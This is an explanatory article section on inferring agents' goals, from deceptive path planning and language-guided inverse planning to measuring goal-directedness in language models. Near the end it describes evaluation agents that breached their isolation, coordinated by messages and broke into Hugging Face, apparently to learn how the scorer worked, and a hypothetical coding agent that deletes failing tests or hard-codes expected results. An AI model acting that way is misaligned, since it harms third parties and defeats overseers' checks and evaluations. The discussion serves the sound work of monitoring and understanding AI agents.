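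Masters and Sardina assumed that the observer doesn't expect deception, which they thought reasonable for a first encounter. An observer who has seen the woman pass A on her way to B several times should stop treating the southern edge as evidence for A. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses this problem. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) notes a different limitation, that planners based on optimisation usually produce one complete route for a single agent in surroundings that don't change.

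### Observers that act to find out more

Carbonell's prison guard could question the prisoner when he couldn't learn enough by watching, but most recognisers can only wait for the next observation. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) lets the observer act to get information, for example by moving a camera, and accounts for the resources this uses, including time taken from the observer's other tasks. In the paper's preliminary experiments, the best behaviour balanced gathering information against finishing those tasks.

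Suppose an observer has seen the woman take two steps along the southern edge, and A and B are each 50% likely to be her goal. The observer can turn a camera towards the row just north of the edge, which she must enter to walk efficiently to B but has no reason to enter if she is walking efficiently to A. If a correct guess is worth 10, guessing now is worth 5 on average. The camera raises this to 10, so turning it is worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is less than 5.

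*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) covers observers who see only part of what happens and must choose such actions under uncertainty. It contrasts this with work by Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021), in which the observer changes the environment so that routes to different goals separate earlier. Either approach can make deception take more effort. If the woman is going to A and knows about the camera, she can still step into the northern row to suggest that she is going to B, but this adds two steps to her route.

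## Inferring the intent of users and of AI agents today

Someone working with a robot usually has no reason to hide her goal, and may say part of it aloud. If she asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are three red keys, the robot still has to work out which one she means. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, has learned much of the everyday knowledge that Wilensky had to write into PAM by hand, so researchers now use these models to infer what people want. Many language models also act as agents, running commands and using websites, and people increasingly need to infer what those agents are trying to do.

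### Proposing goals and scoring them

A language model can propose goals that might explain what a person is doing, and it can estimate how likely the person's actions or words would be if they had a particular goal. Both tasks once needed a plan library.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to help infer a character's preferences from her actions. For a character called Alice, the model generates 20 hypotheses about her preferences from a description of her workplace. At each step, it lists six things she might do next and estimates how likely each would be under each hypothesis. The program then observes what she does and updates the hypotheses.

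This needs no stored plans, but the result depends on how good the model's estimates are. A planner can check them. In Rational Inverse Reasoning, a model proposes explanations of a demonstration and a planner scores them. Zandonati and colleagues measured the planner's contribution by removing its scores. On a real robot arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks, the full system inferred the intended task in 75% of trials, and the version without planner scores never did. After three demonstrations, the full system's plans were right in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. The 75% means three tasks out of four, so the figure could easily change with other tasks. The gap was smaller in a larger test with 35 simulated tasks. On the tasks about where objects should go, success after three demonstrations was 59% with the scores and 22% without.

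The planner also helps decide how specific an explanation should be. Suppose someone moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. Both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" fit. The system generates many efficient ways of doing the simpler task and checks how many keep the mug upright. If only 2% do, the demonstration is about 50 times as likely under the more specific explanation. If nearly all do, it is about equally likely under both.

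### How CLIPS combines actions with words

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, kept the planner for actions and used a language model only for words. Their program, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), assumes that a person plans for herself and her assistant together. It models her behaviour in four steps:

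1. She has a goal, such as reaching the yellow gem in a maze of locked doors.
2. She makes a joint plan for both of them. As in other inverse planning, she is more likely to choose actions with a lower expected cost.
3. She carries out her own part of the plan.
4. She may also speak. If she does, she picks a few important actions from the plan, such as handing over a certain key, and puts them into ordinary words.

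The language model comes in at step 4. Given a planned action in a formal notation and some examples of how people phrase such actions, it supplies the probability of the words the assistant heard. CLIPS adds this up over all the commands that could lie behind those words, then works backwards:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Suppose the woman takes a few steps and asks for the red key. The yellow and blue gems require different red keys, and the green gem requires none. Each gem is equally likely to be her goal beforehand. The first two rows of this table are invented.

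| | Yellow gem | Blue gem | Green gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of her steps | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of her words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Goal, judged by steps alone | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Goal, judged by words alone | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Goal, judged by both | 74% | 25% | 1% |

Her steps are consistent with her wanting the yellow or the green gem, and her words with the yellow or the blue one. Together they suggest that she wants the yellow gem, and so needs the red key to get it.

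The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the goal of the person it is helping. If it has been standing still and assumes they are both following her joint plan, it could conclude that she must want something that requires no help. CLIPS avoids this by counting only her actions as evidence. Goldman and colleagues drew the same distinction between observing an action and performing it.

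CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals the person might have. In one test problem, she asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS chooses the door that leads to both the blue and the green gem, so it can help before it knows which gem she wants. In another, she asks for one red key when her route needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. A program that followed the instruction literally would bring only one, and she would be stuck at the second door.

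Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems with keys and gems and on 25 household problems, such as setting a table. They compared it with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They also showed the gem problems to 100 people. The table gives the average probability each assigned to the real goal.

| Method | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
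|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | Not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | Not tested |

Guessing among the four gems would give 0.25, so GPT-4V did hardly better than chance. However, it saw only the last frame of each animation, and it is now an old model. The comparison between versions of CLIPS is more convincing, because the same planner did much better with both kinds of evidence. The goals CLIPS inferred also correlated closely with people's judgements (0.93).

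CLIPS also helped a simulated human user reach its goals sooner. In the gem problems, plans based on the other methods were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. The simulated user followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes, but real people sometimes give an instruction before they have worked out a plan.

CLIPS evaluates every possible goal, which is practical for four gems or a dozen household tasks but not for everything a person might want to cook. It also can't ask a question when the person's goal is unclear.

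### Language models without a planner

A simpler approach is to give a language model the evidence and ask it for the goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests this on standard planning problems. Each prompt contains the rules of the domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no solved examples (hence "zero-shot"). The model has to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its answer.

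The four domains range from a campus problem with two possible goals to a dockyard problem with plans of about 52 actions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The baseline was the landmark method of Pereira and colleagues, which counts how many of a goal's unavoidable steps the agent has reached. An answer counts as accurate if the real goal is among those tied for first.

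| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS's large apparent lead over the landmark method when there is little evidence comes from returning more goals. With a tenth of the actions, it returned 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark method returned 1.3. Precision, which divides the credit for a right answer by the number of goals returned, was 28% for GPT-OSS and 39% for the landmark method. With all the actions, GPT-OSS had the higher precision, 94% against 89%.

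GPT-4o identified the goal no more accurately when it saw the complete plan than when it saw a tenth of it. However many actions it saw, it was right every time on the campus problems, which had only two possible goals, and about a quarter of the time on the dockyard problems. The researchers conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and didn't combine the actions into a consistent explanation.

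GPT-4o's explanations were also unreliable. In one case, it wrote that no candidate goal included a certain block when several did. The prompt required the scores before the explanation, so the explanation could not guide the scores and may have been written to justify them. All the models also gave less attention to goals in the middle of the list.

Some of the failures reflect the test more than the models' ability to recognize goals. The prompt included no warning that actions might be missing from the sequence. When an action's preconditions had not been met, GPT-OSS sometimes treated the evidence as nonsensical and gave every goal the same score. Qwen often returned nothing. GPT-OSS also produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Part of its lead may therefore come from working through the problem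 at greater length, although Qwen wrote even more and did far worse.

The landmark method took about three seconds per problem, compared with about two minutes for GPT-OSS on the researchers' own computer. A language model adds little in problems like these, where the rules and goals are already written down, and is more useful in settings without such a description, such as an ordinary computer screen.

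### Reading intent from a screen

WIZARD inferred what people were doing from typed commands, but most people now tap and click. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Efros and colleagues (2024) proposed a test in which a model is given the screens and actions from a session and has to state what the user wanted. They took sessions from datasets made for the opposite task, carrying out a given instruction, then hid the instructions and asked people and models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to work them out.

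Scoring a written answer is harder than checking a choice from a list. One method breaks the user's actual intent and the model's answer into separate facts and compares them. Suppose a user wanted to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the model answers that she wanted to book the cheapest flight to Los Angeles. The model is right about the booking and the destination, which are two of the three facts in its answer, so precision is 67%. Its answer also includes two of the three facts in the user's intent, so recall is 67%.

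Even people can't recover every intention from a screen recording. Someone who picks a flight may have chosen it for its price or its departure time, and the screen looks the same either way. Different people's descriptions of the user's intention matched in only 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions. If someone sets out to delete all the emails from one sender and there aren't any, the recording shows only a search with no results.

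Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, wanted to infer a user's intent with models small enough to run on a phone, so that a record of everything the user does could stay on the device. Small models did badly when given a whole session at once, so the researchers split the work in two. One model first summarises each action, using the screens just before and after it for context. A second model then writes the overall intent from those summaries.

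The first model kept guessing at the user's purpose, and a wrong guess could mislead the second model. The researchers had the first model write its guesses in a separate place, then deleted them. The second model learned to invent details because its training examples paired incomplete summaries with complete descriptions of the intent. To stop this, the researchers removed from each description anything the summaries didn't support.

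With this method, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on web sessions and about as well on phone sessions. But the sessions were short, averaging 7.3 steps on the web and 5.5 on phones, and in each one the person had been given a single clear task. *FC-MIR* (2025) notes that real sessions contain many redundant actions. People also often start without a definite aim.

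For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded people in that position. Fifty-four novices spent at least 20 minutes on each open-ended task in programs such as Photoshop and Excel, producing 67.5 hours of video. The novices thought aloud as they worked. The researchers used these comments to label what each person was doing, what they wanted and whether they needed help, but gave models only the screen recordings.

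Inferring intent is difficult because the same action can have different meanings. A novice who presses "undo" five times may be lost, or may be comparing two colours before choosing one. The models had to choose among nine user states, such as exploring options, debugging and frustration. Their accuracy was only 44.6%, though guessing would give 11%. Their accuracy was 55.0% when judging whether and how the user needed help. Telling the models the user's state and intention raised this help score by up to 50.2 percentage points, and the weakest model gained the most.

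That gain suggests that the models could often identify what help to offer once they understood the user. It may overstate what a working assistant could achieve, because the extra information came from the user's comments, which an assistant watching silently wouldn't have. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the labels and the wrong answers for the multiple-choice questions, and people then checked them. Some of the models' apparent errors could therefore come from how Gemini interpreted the comments.

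### When to ask

An assistant that can't tell whether someone is lost can ask her. Like turning a camera to learn more, asking makes sense only if the answer is worth the trouble of getting it. If a kitchen robot would waste five minutes by fetching ingredients for the wrong sauce, and asking would take half a minute, it should ask unless it is more than 90% sure which sauce the cook wants. An assistant has no reason to ask if every answer would lead to the same action, such as unlocking a door that leads to both gems the person might want.

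Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a version of this rule into a cooking robot called BALI. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and gives each one a score. The robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

H = −sum of p × log p over all the dishes

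This is zero when one dish is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n dishes are equally likely. The robot asks when:

H > C × log n

C, the cost of interrupting, is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row. Suppose C starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each turn until it reaches 0.4. If two dishes have probabilities of 70% and 30%, H is 88% of its maximum, so the robot will ask on the second turn. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, H is only 29% of its maximum, and the robot will never ask.

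BALI chooses a question by estimating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty on average. If the dish is either fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait, asking "Do you want something warm or chilled?" would identify it, whereas asking about fruit would reveal nothing. But the rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. It treats a choice between two sauces the same way whether the wrong one would disappoint the cook or cause an allergic reaction.

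The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 possible recipes. This table shows how often BALI's first choice of goal was right, averaged over the steps of each session, when it used the smaller of two language models.

| What the robot knew beforehand | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| No list of recipes | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| The list of recipes | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| The list and many ways of making each recipe | 68.4% | 95.0% |

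The robot needed few questions for this, averaging 1.9 per session in the first row and 1.2 in the last. Questions barely helped in the middle row, so a robot that can ask them must also be able to tell which goals an answer supports. In the last row, the robot did this by counting actions in thousands of stored plans, in effect a plan library, instead of relying on a language model's judgement. That may be why the answers helped so much more.

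The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with real people, all from their own research group, so it is still unclear how often people would tolerate being interrupted. The novices in the screen recordings might find a question harder to answer than the simulated cooks did, because some were still deciding what they wanted.

### Finding the agent

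In the work described so far, the observer knows which part of the scene is the agent. Someone monitoring AI systems may not know this, for instance when several programs are changing the same files and only some of them are pursuing a goal. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) poses this problem with the question "Did the apple *want* to fall off the table?"

In one approach, an agent recognises another by its resemblance to itself. A program first trains by reinforcement learning on a simple game, learning what each action leads to and how valuable each situation is. A second program starts with a copy of this knowledge and watches a different agent play a different game, without being told which moving object is the agent or what actions it takes.

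The observing program tries to predict each new situation as if an agent had chosen it. It estimates what this supposed agent sees, what each available action would do and how much the agent would value the result. It then combines the predicted outcomes, giving more weight to the actions the agent would probably prefer. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and what happens. It also penalizes the program for moving far from its original knowledge or for treating every action as equally likely.

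In the experiment, the first program had learned to collect food on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The agent it watched was heading for an edge of the grid, while a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds of training, the first program could play the edge game far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it watched. Kuhn and colleagues take this as a sign that the program had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy.

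The result is promising but narrow. A random decoy is easy to ignore, because no assumed goal will predict its next move. A ball rolling downhill would be a harder test, since it moves steadily towards one place without having a goal. The researchers also didn't test the system without the knowledge from the food game, so the experiment doesn't show how much that knowledge helped.

### How strongly a system pursues a goal

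Once an observer has found a possible agent, it can ask how far a goal explains what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapted the maximum causal entropy method from inverse reinforcement learning to put a number on this. Their measure compares two predictions of the system's behaviour. One assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other assumes that it pursues a given goal with whatever degree of reliability fits best. Averaged over what the system actually does, and in its simplest form, the score for each decision is:

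log P(action, assuming the goal) − log P(action, assuming random choice)

For example, we might propose that the man who chooses at each step between home and a café has the goal of being in the café. With logarithms to base 2, he scores 1 if he always chooses the café, 0.53 if he chooses it nine times in ten, and 0 if he chooses it half the time, because the goal then doesn't help predict his choices.

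If the goal is unknown, the observer can try a set of goals and keep the best score. The set needs limits, because if the observer may invent a goal for any action in any situation, a lamp that flashes on a fixed schedule gets a perfect score for the goal of flashing on that schedule. MacDermott and colleagues' definition therefore also lets the observer ask whether a system is directed at particular features of the world, such as a room's temperature. In small gridworld experiments, the score fell as the researchers made the agent act at random more often.

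Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal. Their tasks involve working with blocks, for example measuring them or building a tall tower. They first separately test each skill a task needs, then predict how well the model would do if it used those skills fully. Suppose random stacking produces a tower of 40 cm, a model's skills should allow 100 cm, and it builds one of 85 cm. The model has covered 45 of the 60 cm between the random tower and the predicted one, or 75%.

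In tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most did not fully use their abilities. Each model was scored on how fully it did so, and its score was fairly consistent across tasks. The score differed from the model's plain task performance, so a capable model could still use its skills poorly. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect.

This measure would not by itself reveal a hidden goal. A model that builds a low tower may have stopped measuring the blocks too soon, or it may be pursuing a different goal. The separate skill tests might also have overestimated what it could do when combining those skills.

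### Estimating a language model's rewards

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to avoid toxic text. In that training, a reward model scores what the language model writes, and the language model learns to write text that scores well. The researchers tried to recover the scoring from the text alone. Their best reconstructed reward models matched human preferences in more than 80% of cases, and the researchers could use one to train another language model to be less toxic.

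These models were a good place to start because the researchers knew what the training had rewarded and could check their inferences against it. They also found that different reward functions could explain the same model's behaviour, the problem Ng and Russell had described for any policy. Suppose one reconstructed reward penalises insults and another penalises a list of rude words. Both would explain polite answers to ordinary questions. An observer could distinguish between them by asking the model to quote a rude word from a dictionary, or to insult someone without using any rude words. Such tests matter more when an agent's goal is unknown, because there is no original reward to check against.

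### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a short independent investigation. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be acting mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

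That reading is plausible because the agents were doing a scored task, and an agent that has learned to get high scores has a reason to find out what earns them. METR also examined the agents' reasoning and how they worked together, not just their actions. Written reasoning can state an agent's aim when its actions would fit several, but the agent may leave out or misdescribe what led it to act.

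It is hard to tell from the break-in alone whether an agent wanted the answers or wanted to understand the scorer. The answers and information about the scorer might be in the same place, so an agent looking for either would take many of the same steps. Its later actions are better evidence. An agent that wanted the answers should use them and stop looking, while one that wanted to understand the scorer should keep studying it even after finding them. An agent that never found any answers gives little evidence either way, because it had no chance to use or ignore them.

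Understanding the scorer could also be a subgoal. If the agents wanted to know how it worked so that they could score higher, stealing answers would have served the same purpose, and an agent unable to learn how the scorer worked might have tried that instead. METR would then be right about what the agents were doing, but what they would do next time would remain an open question. Locking away the answers would stop an agent that wants only those, but an agent trying to raise its score by any available means would look for another way.

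The number of agents is weaker support than it seems. Agents that read each other's messages can pick up an aim from them, so 700 agents with the same apparent motive are not 700 independent observations. If all the agents wanted to understand the scorer, something else must explain why about 500 didn't join the attack, such as not having seen the messages or treating the attack as off limits. "Mainly" also allows for a minority that did want the answers.

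### Whether there is a goal to infer

Inferring an AI agent's goal assumes that it has one, but a language model may not have anything stable enough to call a goal. It learned from text by many people and can continue almost any of it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. With a different prompt, the same model might play someone who wants the opposite. On this view, an observer who infers a goal from one conversation has learned about the character, and shouldn't expect the same goal in the next conversation.

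The usual reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system can be treated as having beliefs and desires when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. The observer doesn't have to find a goal stored inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues' measure quantifies this idea by giving a goal a high score only if it predicts behaviour much better than chance.

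The prediction has to be about new behaviour, because some goal will fit whatever has already happened. Suppose a coding agent has several times deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program. It may want the tests to pass by any means, or it may have a habit of deleting tests. An observer can compare these hypotheses by making the tests impossible to delete. The first predicts that the agent will find another way to make them pass, perhaps by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. The second predicts that it will keep trying to delete them or give up. If the first hypothesis gives each of the agent's next ten choices a probability of 0.8 and the second gives each 0.5, those choices favour the first by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110.

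The same procedure can show that the objection is right about a particular system. If a goal predicts the agent's behavior only until someone rewords the prompt, the observer should attribute that goal only to the model under the original prompt. Everitt and colleagues' results give some reason to expect more stability, since the models' scores were consistent across tasks. But the researchers had told the models what to aim for, so the scores were consistent only in how fully the models pursued an assigned goal.

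Someone who holds the objection could accept all of this and still deny that the coding agent wants anything. For an observer deciding whether to let it run overnight, the disagreement matters only if the two sides expect the agent to behave differently.
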